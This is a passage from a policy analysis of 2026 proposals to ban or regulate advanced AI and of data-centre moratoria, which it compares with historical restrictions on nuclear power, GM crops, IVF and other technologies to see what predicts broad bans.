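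The SAFE AI draft is the closest to what Amodei asked for, since it includes both inside evaluators and limits on speed. Its main difference from the Sanders and Casar bill is that companies could keep developing AI during the 18 months before most of its measures started. Supporters of the bill could reasonably object that 18 months is a long time, especially if Amodei is right that a catastrophe might be possible within 6 to 12 months. Supporters of the draft could reply that a government can easily leave a pause in place for years by failing to finish the rules.

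California already has a targeted law, SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in 2025 after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047, the year before. It took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on companies with annual revenues above $500 million, which must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and explain how they have followed it when they release a new model. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state, and the law protects employees who report dangers. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

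SB 53 easily passes the tests of overbreadth because it doesn't let the state block a model. Its weakness is that its threshold is based on the amount of computing, which is only a rough guide to danger, like the number of DNA letters in the EU's rules on gene editing. On September 18, 2026, Newsom signed an order to speed up a California law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies.

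The table compares the proposals with the law that California has passed.

| Measure | What it would do to the most advanced AI | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar bill | Ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced development until a new department writes rules | Not law |
| British bill | Ban superintelligence, automated AI research and work on certain dangerous skills | Not law, and the government opposes it |
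| MONITOR Act | Require approval before release | Not law |
| SAFE AI Act | Put evaluators inside companies and allow limits on the growth of capabilities | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act | Let a regulator block dangerous models, without binding safety standards | Not law |
| California's SB 53 | Require safety plans and incident reports | In force |

### A lawsuit that quotes the companies

On November 12, several nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking to block further development of the most advanced AI models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). One plaintiff is Public Citizen, the consumer group founded by Ralph Nader, who tried to shut down or restrict twenty nuclear plants in the 1970s.

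The lawsuit relies on California's existing laws against unfair business practices, so it can proceed without action by Congress or the president. It cites statements by the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity. Executives may sign statements about extinction to persuade legislators to write safety rules, but a plaintiff can present them as admissions that the companies knowingly endanger people.

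This lawsuit is more directly connected to developers' warnings than any other attempt to halt AI in 2026. The plaintiffs might have sued without those warnings, since they could still have cited independent scientists and the summer's security incidents. But a judge may give more weight to a company's description of its own product than to a critic's. A court order would probably be a poor substitute for a targeted rule, because the companies' statements are mostly about AI in general and a judge has no department of specialists or process for approving individual models.

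### The Trump administration's response

President Trump could have turned these warnings into federal policy, but he resisted for most of the autumn. On September 14, two days after Amodei's essay, he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. The following week he told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. He also said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". He said he preferred that word, which Sanders and Casar used for something nobody should be allowed to build, because "artificial" made the technology sound fake.

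Trump's tone then softened. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that month, the United States announced talks with China about AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. On October 4, Trump created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, the Washington Examiner reported. According to Amodei's November essay, a White House accord also recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators. In early November, Reuters quoted Trump as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the country far behind China.

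He still has not accepted binding regulation. On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. The warnings may have helped change his language, and the incidents surely did too, but the result so far is a task force, talks and voluntary commitments.

The administration imposed one kind of legally binding restriction, the export controls that began in June after Amazon's report about Anthropic's safeguards. The president opposed regulation in principle, but he intervened more abruptly than California did with its law, partly because he had no established rules to apply.

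### Whether the warnings caused the proposals

The September warnings came too late to have prompted either ban. Sanders and Casar announced theirs nine days before Amodei's essay and several days before news of Coxon's resignation. The bill they later released kept the main elements they had announced: a permanent ban, a pause, a new department and prison sentences of up to 20 years. If the definition changed at all, it became slightly narrower. The warnings don't explain the bill's breadth, though they may have brought it more attention and some endorsements from AI company staff.

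The companies' earlier statements contributed to the argument for a ban. In the September 3 press release, Sanders said that the leaders of the major companies "publicly acknowledge" that they don't fully understand their technology and that it is escaping their control. The release also quoted OpenAI's promise to "halt further development" if it could not operate safely, and similar commitments from Meta and Anthropic. Sanders and Casar presented their bill as a way to hold the companies to these promises. However, the bill would stop all of the companies at once, while each company had promised to stop under certain conditions that it would judge for itself.

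Security incidents explain the timing much better than the companies' warnings do. The companies' leaders had been talking about extinction since 2023, and their promises to pause were at least a year old. Dahlkamp and Brugger (2026) reported in early September, in *Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar call for ban on artificial superintelligence*, that the call for a ban followed "a string of AI-powered cyberattacks". Amodei also cited the OpenAI incident as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down. The same event therefore led a developer to warn and legislators to propose a ban, and the two would have occurred close together even if Sanders had read nothing by Amodei.

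Concern about jobs probably explains why Sanders and Casar acted first. Both were already warning about mass job losses and the power of large technology companies. Sanders had been the first member of Congress to call for a moratorium on new data centres, and in June he proposed a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies to pay for a public wealth fund. But concern about jobs doesn't explain the contents of the September bill, which is about AI that people can't control. A bill meant to protect jobs would more naturally restrict how employers use AI, or share the profits as Sanders's June proposal would.

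The midterm elections in November gave politicians another reason to act. The Associated Press reported that possible 2028 presidential candidates, including Newsom and Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, had rushed to publish AI plans in the weeks before the Sanders and Casar bill. The elections explain why so many proposals appeared at once, but not why some politicians wanted a ban and others wanted oversight. They also don't explain the British bill, since ControlAI and its allies in Parliament had been working towards a halt since at least January.

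The September warnings are more likely to have influenced the targeted proposals. Amodei asked for evaluators inside companies and limits on the pace of progress, and by December a draft in Congress contained both. This is consistent with specific requests shaping laws, but similar wording doesn't prove it. Banks already have resident examiners, as Amodei noted, so congressional staff could have borrowed the idea from banking without reading his essay.

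## Moratoria on data centres

The bans on superintelligence were still proposals in December 2026, but by then governments had halted some of the construction that AI depends on. Companies train and run AI models in data centres, buildings full of computers that use a lot of electricity and often water for cooling. In July, New York became the first American state to pause permits for the largest data centres, and hundreds of towns, cities and counties have also paused or banned them. These halts would be good evidence that alarm leads to poorly targeted restrictions if warnings about AI had caused them, because blocking a data centre does nothing to make a model safer.

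### New York's order

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order 62 on July 14. It stopped the state's environmental department from issuing discretionary permits for any data centre that could draw 50 megawatts or more, roughly what 40,000 American homes use on average. The pause lasts until another state agency has studied how large data centres affect the electricity grid, water, air and nearby communities. Hochul has said the study will take about a year, but Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) notes that the order sets no deadline.

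Projects whose applications were complete before July 14 can go ahead, as can those that need only local permits. The order also exempts data centres used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or certain kinds of research. It gives the state's development agency 60 days to produce guidance for towns that want a developer to pay for things like roads or child care. Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026) lists other parts of Hochul's plan, including making developers contribute to grid upgrades and reconsidering their tax breaks.

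The legislature had passed a stricter bill on June 4, by 44–16 in the Senate and 102–39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. The bill would pause permits for data centres of 20 megawatts or more for one year and create separate electricity and water rates for large data centres. Hochul's staff called the bill complicated and said an order was the fastest way to act. *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul* (Hughes, 2026) reported that the bill was still awaiting her decision in early September.

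### Maine's veto and Texas's short pause

Maine nearly became the first state to pause construction of large data centres. In April its legislature voted to block new data centres of 20 megawatts or more for about 18 months, until November 2027, while a council studied the grid and electricity prices. Governor Janet Mills wanted an exemption for a data centre planned at a retired paper mill in the town of Jay, but legislators rejected it, according to Governing's *A First-of-Its-Kind State Ban Targets Energy-Hungry Data Centers* (2026). Mills vetoed the bill and said she would have signed it with the exemption, as The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers* recounts. Maine still ended its tax incentives for data centres and set up an advisory council.

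Governor Greg Abbott of Texas said in November 2025 that he wanted the state to be an "epicenter of AI development". The following August, as he campaigned for re-election and rural voters complained about new projects, he halted new data centre connections to the grid until officials had audited the projects' power use, water use and tax breaks. BloombergNEF estimated that the halt affected almost 49.8 gigawatts of projects and put about a fifth of the national pipeline at risk of delay, Utility Dive reported. *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers* (Cobler, 2026) reports that on September 21 Abbott also told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits to data centres.

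The permit freeze was incomplete and temporary. *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds* (Baddour, 2026) reports that two campaign groups found 35 permitting actions in the weeks after Abbott's order. His Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called the pause "a scam" and predicted that he would lift it right after the election. Abbott lost on November 3. Ten days later, his office told the regulator that the grid operator had finished gathering information, and permits resumed by November 16, according to *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win* (Mesa, 2026). *Texas Resumes Data Center Permits After Abbott's Pause* (Focal News, 2026) reports that Hinojosa has promised a new moratorium in January.

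### Hundreds of local halts

ABC 10 News San Diego's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026) gave the most recent national count, on October 7. Other counts vary widely. The Bipartisan Policy Center found 54 local moratoria in July, according to S&P Global, while Adhikari (2026), in *Data Center Moratorium 2026 Tracker*, counted 632 places in September by searching the records of local government meetings. No central register exists, so the total depends on how thoroughly researchers search and what they count. Comparing these figures therefore can't show how quickly moratoria are spreading. Chang (2026), in *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans*, provides better evidence, reporting that most of the 300 or more local bans and moratoria adopted between 2023 and June 2026 date from 2026.

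*Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reports that most local governments have chosen a pause while they write development standards. Some have gone further. *Data Centers* (Urbano, 2026) reports that Woodford County adopted Kentucky's first permanent ban in September.

On November 3, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures about data centres and voted against the industry in 40 (Williams, 2026, *Voters Reject Data Centers In 40 Of 41 Ballot Measures*). Campaigners tend to seek votes where they expect to win, so these results overstate opposition nationwide. Opposition is still broad, though. In a Gallup poll from March, seven in ten people opposed building an AI data centre in their area, and 48 per cent strongly opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Here are the states and cities pushing back against data centers*.

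### What officials said they were worried about

Officials have mostly talked about utility bills, water and noise. Hochul said that progress "shouldn't arrive with a higher utility bill", and mentioned water supplies and noise pollution (King, 2026, *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium*). Her order's stated aim is to keep ordinary customers from paying for grid upgrades for data centres. New York's study will also consider the state's climate goals. Abbott wrote that data centres must "pay their own way" and protect the state's grid and water. After the November votes, *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) described concerns about electricity costs, land use and local control, and *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) described anger over utility costs and pollution.

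*Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (Bernard, 2026) offers the best evidence on whether fear of AI is behind these laws. Bernard, who tracks data centre bills for an environmental justice group, examined 473 bills from the 2026 state legislatures. He found that dislike of AI products is a common motive for some activists, but that the issue is "almost entirely absent" from the bills.

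New York's exemptions are further evidence that Governor Hochul was not trying to slow AI down. They cover Empire AI, a research consortium that exists to give the state's universities computing power for AI, according to MeriTalk SLG's *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year*. Hochul was also promoting the use of AI within the state government at the time.

The timing of the moratoria doesn't fit the AI companies' warnings well either. The companies' leaders warned of extinction in 2023, but most of the moratoria came three years later. The warnings of September 2026 came after New York's order, Abbott's first pause and more than 300 local halts. The timing fits the rush to build much better. By May 2026, requests to connect data centres to New York's grid totalled nearly 12 gigawatts, of which more than 8 had joined the queue in 2025.

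The data centre moratoria that took effect were about local burdens. The proposal most openly concerned with AI risk, a national moratorium proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, has not passed. It would last until Congress passed comprehensive AI safety laws and broad protections for workers. In July, Sanders told Politico that his reasons for slowing down included the economy, privacy, children's mental health and "existential threats as well" (Long and Webb (2026), in *‘I wouldn't call it panic’*).

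### Governments restrict what they control

Warnings about AI could still have helped indirectly. A town council decides what a company may build on a field outside town, although it has no control over how OpenAI tests a model. States control environmental permits and tax breaks, have some power over grid connections, and in some cases own the land. In July, Oregon's governor ordered officials to cancel the sale of a site in Salem for a data centre, according to Iceotope's *Where compute goes when the moratoriums hit, part 1*.

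Suppose a council votes on a data centre moratorium. One resident fears a higher electricity bill, another fears losing a job to AI, and a third has read that AI might escape human control. All three can support the moratorium, and the council can justify it by citing electricity prices without settling whether the third resident is right. General unease about AI can thus become a limit on data centres. California similarly cited the cost of nuclear waste when it stopped new reactors, because federal law did not let it regulate radiation safety.

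Local moratoria may be more likely when higher levels of government lack stronger rules. LAist's *California cities pull the plug on data centers* (2026) describes cities acting because state regulation had not kept up. It reports at least 26 resolutions, moratoria or bans passed or proposed since June.

Some evidence supports this explanation. Long and Webb list general unease with AI as a cause of the opposition, along with energy costs and water scarcity. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, support for banning a local data centre fell sharply when the alternative included mandatory safeguards. So some voters were objecting at least partly to unregulated AI. The absence of this objection from state bills doesn't rule it out, since legislators have good reason to give the grounds that are easiest to defend.

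But none of this shows how many moratoria would have failed without worries about AI. People also oppose power lines and warehouses near their homes. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) notes that some governments have restricted data centres before any developer proposed one. This could reflect unease about AI or what officials had heard from neighbouring counties. A more convincing test would compare places with similar electricity prices and building plans but different levels of concern about AI. Unease about AI also includes worries about jobs and children that people could have formed without hearing from any AI company. At most, the evidence suggests that concern about AI added some votes to a movement that electricity bills and construction would probably have started anyway.

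### Thresholds, exemptions and end dates

The details of these moratoria vary a great deal. The local examples in this table come from Urbano; Iceotope, which sells cooling equipment; and the AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums*, a guide from a research group that recommends such measures.

| Measure | What it covers | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| New York's order | 50 megawatts or more, with exemptions by use | When the state completes its study |
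| Maine's vetoed bill | 20 megawatts or more, with no exemption for existing projects | November 2027 |
| Sarasota County, Florida | 50 megawatts or more | July 2027 at the earliest |
| Minneapolis | More than 350,000 square feet | After six months |
| Groton, Connecticut | More than 5,000 square feet at first, and later more than 12,500 | The first halt lasted a year, and a ban followed |
| Woodford County, Kentucky | Data centres in the county | No end date |

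Whether these measures are too broad depends on which danger they are meant to address. New York's order fits concerns about the grid fairly well, because its megawatt threshold is based on how much power a building draws. It would be a poor response to AI risk, because it could stop a data centre that stores bank records or streams films, while a company could still train a dangerous model in another state and offer it to New Yorkers.

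The thresholds are a crude way to separate large projects from small ones. A 51-megawatt data centre with its own power supply has to wait, while a 49-megawatt one that relies entirely on the public grid does not. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects to such "arbitrary ceilings" because they leave the underlying problems unsolved. Developers may also design data centres to fall just below the limit.

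New York does worst on the third test. During the pause, a project above the threshold can't get a permit by paying for grid upgrades or using less water, unless it is exempt. This matters because data centre designs differ. Cardinal News, a Virginia news site, published the view that modern cooling systems that recirculate their water have arguably made the concern about water moot, though Iceotope says on its page that such cooling doesn't fix the problem.

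Most of the measures do better on the fourth test. Maine's bill had an end date, and New York's order ends when a study is complete, the kind of link to evidence that the European Commission recommends. But a study can run late, as did the policy that was meant to end the 2014 pause on gain-of-function research.

Local moratoria have so far stopped little construction. The research firm SemiAnalysis checked individual projects and found that moratoria often do not cover a project's site, permit or timeline. Of about 21 gigawatts planned in areas with moratoria, only three projects totalling about 2.3 gigawatts (about 11 per cent) were likely to face delays, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. This share excludes the Texas permit freeze. SemiAnalysis expected 38 gigawatts to come online across the country in 2027.

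### Time to write rules

Supporters value the delay itself. Anna Kelles, a member of the New York Assembly, argues that the state should study the combined effect of many data centres before it issues more permits (Kelles, in *Data Center Moratorium Executive Order Response*). This is a strong argument for a pause, because an official who reviews one application at a time may find each project acceptable even if the grid can't support all of them. A mistaken approval is also hard to correct once the data centre is running. The AI Now Institute recommends a pause of at least 180 days so that residents have time to hear about the plans and respond.

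In *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*, Turner Lee and West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, argue that governments need to hold companies accountable and that a moratorium doesn't do this. A pause on new permits doesn't reduce the water used by existing data centres, of which New York already has more than 130, or change who pays for their power lines. Those problems need rules that apply after a data centre opens.

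The same objection applies with more force to AI itself. Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* calls a data centre moratorium a "double-bank shot at AI safety" because it regulates buildings to limit computing power, which supporters hope will reduce the danger from AI. The article shares many of Sanders's concerns but argues that combining safety, jobs and utility costs in one bill makes Congress less likely to deal with any of them. From the left, Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026) argues that moratoria won't give the public control over how AI develops.

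States can write rules without stopping construction first. According to Bernard, they had enacted 47 bills or resolutions on data centres by the end of July 2026. Of these, sixteen imposed new regulations, nine reduced incentives and twelve required data or a study. Maine created its council and ended its tax breaks even though the moratorium failed. A pause makes more sense where developers could finish many projects before the rules are ready, and it gives companies a reason to help finish the rules. But a governor can also use a pause to appear decisive while avoiding decisions, as Hinojosa accused Abbott of doing in Texas.

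## What predicted a ban across the cases

New York halted large data centres without any accident to prompt it, while France kept its reactors after both Chernobyl and Fukushima. No single cause explains both decisions. Comparing many cases gives a better idea of which conditions tend to accompany broad restrictions, although there are too few cases to prove much.

### Fifteen decisions

The table compares 15 decisions. The second column lists the tests of overbreadth that each restriction fails. A restriction fails test 1 if it covers more than the warning did, test 2 if it treats low and high risks alike, test 3 if it provides no way to get permission, and test 4 if it has neither an end date nor a review. The other columns show eight possible predictors. "Safety rule available" means officials could have used a targeted rule or licensing system instead of a ban. "Strong defenders" are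 organised groups with money or influence that wanted the technology. A question mark after a score means the score is doubtful, and a question mark alone means the evidence is too thin to give one.

| Case | Tests failed | Developers raised the alarm | Safety rule available | Recent accident or scandal | Trust in regulator | Public saw a benefit | Strong defenders | Who decided | What the rule applied to |
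|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, reactors, 1976 | 2, 3, 4 | No | No | Yes? | Low | No | Yes | Legislature | All new reactors |
| Austria, reactors, 1978 | 2, 3, 4 | No | Yes? | No | Low? | No | Yes | Voters, then parliament | All fission power |
| Germany, reactors, 2011 | 1?, 2, 3, 4 | No | Yes | Yes | Low? | No | Yes | Coalition and parliament | All reactors |
| EU, GM crops, 1999 | 1, 2, 3 | No | Yes | Yes | Low | No | No? | National ministers | Technique |
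| Kenya, GM food and crops, 2012 | 1, 2, 3, 4? | No | Yes | Yes? | Low? | No? | No? | Cabinet | Technique |
| Florida, weather modification, 2025 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | No | Yes | No | Low | No | No | Legislature | Purpose |
| New York, data centres, 2026 | 3 | No | No? | No | ? | No | Yes | Governor | Electricity demand |
| US, gain-of-function research, 2014 | 1, 2? | No? | No | Yes | Low? | No | Yes? | Federal government | Expected result |
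| US, recombinant DNA, 1976 | 1 | Yes | Yes | No | High? | No? | Yes | Research agency | Technique, graded by risk |
| France, reactors, after 1986 | None | No | Yes | Yes | High? | Yes? | Yes | Central government | Each plant |
| Finland, reactors, after 1986 | None | No | Yes | Yes | High? | No? | Yes | Parliament | Each plant |
| US, GM crops, from 1986 | None | No | Yes | Yes | High | Yes | Yes | Several agencies | Mixed |
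| CFCs, 1987 | None | No | No? | Yes? | High? | Yes | Yes | Treaty members | Chemical formula |
| Britain, in vitro fertilisation, 1990 | None | No | Yes | No | High | Yes | Yes | Parliament | Each clinic or project |
| US, frontier AI, 2023–2026 | None? | Yes | No | Yes | ? | Yes | Yes | Congress and president | No federal law |

The first six restrictions fail at least three tests, so they count as broad here. The score for AI is doubtful because of the export controls of June 2026. Mirror life is missing because no government has yet decided what to do about it.

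### In vitro fertilisation

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) drew serious early warnings but did not end in a ban in Britain, so it is a useful check on the other cases. Doctors fertilise an egg outside the body and place the embryo in the womb. In 1971 Britain's Medical Research Council refused to fund the physiologist Robert Edwards and the gynaecologist Patrick Steptoe, partly because nobody had first shown that the method was safe in other primates. The biologist James Watson warned Edwards at a meeting that year that babies might be born damaged. In 1972 an editorial in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* called for a moratorium.

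The first IVF baby, Louise Brown, was born healthy in July 1978. In 1984, a British government committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended a licensing authority and a 14-day limit on growing embryos in the laboratory. Opponents nearly got embryo research banned before Parliament adopted licensing. A bill from the MP Enoch Powell passed an early vote in February 1985 by 238 to 66, but ran out of time. Doctors and scientists set up a voluntary licensing body that year, and in 1990 Parliament passed a law that requires clinics and embryo researchers to hold a licence.

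The United States blocked federal funding for IVF research without deciding to. Federal rules from 1975 required an ethics board to review this research before the government could fund it. The board found the research acceptable in principle in 1979, but the government let the board lapse the following year. Without a board to review proposals, researchers could not get federal funding until Congress dropped the requirement in 1993, though private clinics still opened in the meantime.

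The British case shows that frightening warnings about IVF could end in licensing rather than a ban. There had been no disaster, infertile couples could see what they stood to gain, and Warnock's committee had given Parliament a detailed alternative to a ban. Because IVF had all these advantages at once, the case doesn't show which mattered most.

### Developers' warnings and ready-made rules

Developers raised the alarm in only two of the 15 cases, recombinant DNA and AI, and neither has led to a broad ban. The best comparison is between recombinant DNA in the United States and GM crops in Europe, since both technologies move genes between organisms. Biologists warned about recombinant DNA, while companies reassured people about GM crops, yet Europe's halt was much broader. The claim that developers' warnings cause broad bans therefore fails. Such warnings may still add to the pressure for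 a ban, but two cases can't show how often.

Protest from outside the industry did not reliably predict a ban either. In *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, Kolb compared anti-nuclear movements in 18 rich democracies before Chernobyl. Kolb scored each movement's strength from 0 to 8 and measured its success by the share of intended reactors that the country cancelled or closed, excluding those closed for purely technical or economic reasons. France gave up none of its programme although its movement scored 8, while the Netherlands gave up 60 per cent with a movement that scored 3. Across all the countries, the correlation between strength and success was 0.34, which could easily be chance in such a small sample (*p* = 0.076).

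Having a ready-made safety rule also failed to predict whether officials would avoid a broad ban. Five of the six broad restrictions replaced or overrode a rule that officials could have used, and only five of the other nine cases had one. Graded rules were available both when Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted genetic research and when Kenya halted GM food. Cambridge adopted the rules within seven months, while Kenya's ban lasted ten years.

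The difference may be that a group of Cambridge residents had studied the rules and told the council they would work. This fits the expected-loss comparison and the AI Policy Institute's poll, in which offering safeguards reduced support for banning local data centres. Rules probably do make a ban less likely, but only when people believe they will work.

### Accidents explain the timing

Germany is the clearest test of whether accidents matter. The same chancellor and coalition extended the lives of the country's reactors in 2010 and began closing them after Fukushima in 2011, although the reactors had hardly changed in between.

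Accidents have a similar effect in a much larger sample. Kim, Yasmine and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges in nuclear energy adoption*, studied 51 countries that had shown interest in nuclear power but had no working commercial reactor by 2020. They used logistic regression to estimate how much each factor changed the odds that a country would drop or postpone its plans in a given year. The odds were 2.3 to 3.1 times as high in the year of a major nuclear accident and the two years after it. If the chance in an ordinary year were 5 per cent, odds 2.6 times as high would raise it to about 12 per cent.

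The study uses the same accident years for every country, so other worldwide events in those years could explain some of the effect. But Mehic (2023), in *The Electoral Consequences of Environmental Accidents*, found an effect within Sweden by comparing areas that received different amounts of fallout from Chernobyl. After adjusting for earlier views on nuclear power, Mehic found that voters in areas with heavy fallout were more likely to support the Greens. Opposition to nuclear power rose in those areas, mainly among people who followed local media closely.

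Accidents do not predict how broad a restriction will be. Two-thirds of the broad restrictions (four of six) followed an accident, scandal or scare, as did two-thirds of the other decisions (six of nine). After Fukushima, safety requirements generally rose around the world, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2019), while some countries phased out nuclear power and others kept using it. *The effects of the Fukushima disaster on nuclear energy debates and policies*, which compared 12 democracies, suggests that a disaster is more likely to change policy when opponents mobilise intensely. Intense mobilisation isn't always enough, as the French movement in Kolb's study shows.

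Kim and colleagues found that a change of national leader roughly doubled the odds of a country dropping its nuclear programme. This was the one other consistent influence they found, and it is not in the table. The result was similar when they counted only new leaders who relied on different political or social groups from their predecessors. The first German phase-out fits this pattern, as it followed a change of government.

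### Trust and visible benefits

Of the factors in the table, trust in the regulator best matches the outcomes. It was low in all six cases that ended in broad bans and high in six of the seven other cases with a trust score. In Britain, Parliament licensed IVF in 1990, but supermarkets and shoppers rejected GM food in 1999, after the mad cow scandal of 1996.

However, the trust column also has the most question marks. Few of these countries surveyed trust just before the decision, and it is easy to infer distrust of a regulator afterwards from the ban itself. Trust may also fall during a campaign for a ban. France fits the pattern poorly, because officials there misled people about fallout from Chernobyl and the country still kept its nuclear programme. Trust remains a predictor, but someone would need to measure it in advance to show that it causes anything.

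People in Britain also had a reason to want IVF that they lacked for GM soy. The best test of whether visible benefits matter comes from the EU. In June 2000, it approved insulin glargine, a diabetes drug made in genetically modified *E. coli*. The bacteria belong to the K12 strain, which biologists had worried about in 1974. Ministers had said a year earlier that they would stop approving GM crops, and their governments were refusing modified maize when the EU approved the drug.

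The drug and the crop are an imperfect comparison, because the bacteria stay inside a factory and patients inject only a purified protein, so the drug threatens the environment less than a crop in a field does. A separate law also covers medicines. Still, none of the six broad restrictions took away something that ordinary people could easily see they needed, while five of the other nine cases involved such a benefit. Treaty members likewise let companies make CFCs for asthma inhalers after the general deadline. A visible benefit probably protects a technology, though Finland kept nuclear power without much visible benefit.

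### Organised interests

Florida, Kenya and the EU imposed broad restrictions on technologies with few powerful local defenders. The other three broad restrictions were on nuclear power, which had strong defenders in Austria, California and Germany. Strong defenders therefore seem to make broad restrictions less likely, but they don't always prevent them.

A country's existing investment in a technology may matter more than lobbying. In Kolb's study, Denmark, Ireland, Luxembourg and Norway had planned reactors but had none when the protests began, and all four gave up their whole programmes. The other 14 countries gave up an average of 26 per cent. Sweden, a neighbour of Denmark with a similar political system, already had reactors and gave up only 8 per cent of its programme before Chernobyl. But the Danish public was also more hostile to nuclear power, so investment can't explain all of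 the difference between the two countries.

Competitors can have the opposite influence. *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) gives some support to Ng's argument that oil companies spread fear of nuclear power. It matches donations from fossil fuel companies to 37,203 votes by members of the US Congress on nuclear bills between 1979 and 2014. After Chernobyl, but not before, members who received more of this money were less likely to vote for nuclear power, especially on close votes. In Britain, MPs sponsored by mining unions became much more likely to speak against nuclear power after the accident, but did not speak more about other public safety issues. This suggests that the coal industry's interests explain the change, rather than a general concern for safety.

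The study is less convincing about how much this slowed construction. It compares 34 countries and, after adjusting for differences in wealth or long-run trends, finds that net growth in working reactors fell by 1.0 to 1.2 a year in each democracy after Chernobyl, compared with about 0.3 elsewhere. Qian (2023), in *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, had found a larger slowdown in democracies with big fossil fuel reserves. But reactors take many years to build, and American utilities had almost stopped starting new ones by 1979, so few could have opened in the United States in the 1990s even without Chernobyl.

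IIIEE, an environmental economics institute at Lund University in Sweden, gives a simpler explanation, based on a study of 70 countries. Most rich or large countries with fast-growing electricity demand had already adopted nuclear power by the 1990s, so few new markets were left.

Economic studies of GM crops have a similar weakness. In 2005 Kym Anderson and Lee Ann Jackson used a model of world trade to work out who gained from Europe's halt. They found that the halt left European farmers better off, despite the higher yields they gave up, because it protected them from foreign competitors who would have gained more from the crops. This helps explain why European farmers didn't fight the halt, but it doesn't show that they caused it.

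### Who decides, and what happens in a deadlock

Researchers usually compare France and Germany to test the effect of political systems, because both had large nuclear industries and strong protest movements. Resources' *The Nuclear Power Controversy in Western Europe* describes how German opponents used the courts and the powers of the federal states to delay reactors. French opponents had fewer such opportunities.

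Herbert Kitschelt's *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986) turns this contrast into a general theory. It sorts four democracies by how open they are to outsiders' demands and how well each state can carry out its decisions.

| | State carries out decisions effectively | State struggles to carry them out |
|---|---|---|
| Open to outsiders | Sweden | United States |
| Closed to outsiders | France | West Germany |

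On this theory, Swedish opponents could change policy through ordinary politics, while French opponents could neither change it nor stop the government from building. In the United States and West Germany, opponents could delay construction for years without winning a clear change of policy. The theory is plausible, but it can't be tested by comparing countries in the same category, because each category has only one.

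The results from Kolb's larger sample are more mixed. Kolb built an index of openness from six features, including federalism, referendums and the strength of the courts. It had almost no correlation with the movements' success across all 18 countries (0.11), but a clear one (0.51, *p* = 0.017) across the 14 left after Kolb excluded those without reactors. Kolb also rates Germany as one of the most open countries and Sweden as one of the most closed, the reverse of Kitschelt's classification. This disagreement makes openness a shaky predictor.

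The strongest predictor in Kolb's study was conflict among political parties, with a correlation of 0.63 across all 18 countries (*p* = 0.002) and 0.59 in the smaller group. But Kolb gives the highest conflict score to countries where a major party opposed new reactors or wanted to abandon nuclear power. A country with such a party is already partway to a ban, so this predictor explains less than the correlation suggests.

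*Same events, different trajectories* (Dei, Locatelli and colleagues, 2025) examines four European countries and argues that conditions before an accident decide what happens after it. France and Italy depended on oil to a similar degree in 1973, at 69 and 75 per cent, but only France expanded nuclear power quickly. Dei and colleagues attribute this to France's centralised government, public money and existing industry. They attribute much of the different outcome in Italy and Germany to direct democracy. This explanation fits Italy, but Germany never held a national referendum on nuclear power, and its phase-out was passed by parliament. The argument may also rely on hindsight, since it is easy to call a nuclear industry resilient once it has survived.

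The outcome when nobody can agree seems to matter more than the number of veto points, because a veto can block either an approval or a ban. In the EU, a new GM crop needed approval, so a minority of governments could stop it. Federal funding for American IVF research also needed approval, which was unavailable once the ethics board had gone. In Congress, by contrast, the bills on recombinant DNA failed and research continued. California's nuclear law needed a majority in the legislature to pass, but the ban now continues for as long as the federal government does nothing.

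This explains halts that stay in place without repeated votes, but not Germany's phase-out, which a large majority chose. Democracy is not a good predictor either. Kim and colleagues found that democracies were no more likely than other countries to drop their nuclear plans in a given year. Democracies seemed slower to revive them, but that result disappeared when the researchers accounted for lasting differences between countries.

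### The wording of the law

The wording of a law is the easiest predictor to test because it can differ while almost everything else stays the same. The best example is the EU court's 2018 ruling, which treated gene-edited rapeseed differently from irradiated rapeseed with the same mutation. The plants, governments and public mood were the same, so only the legal definition can explain the difference.

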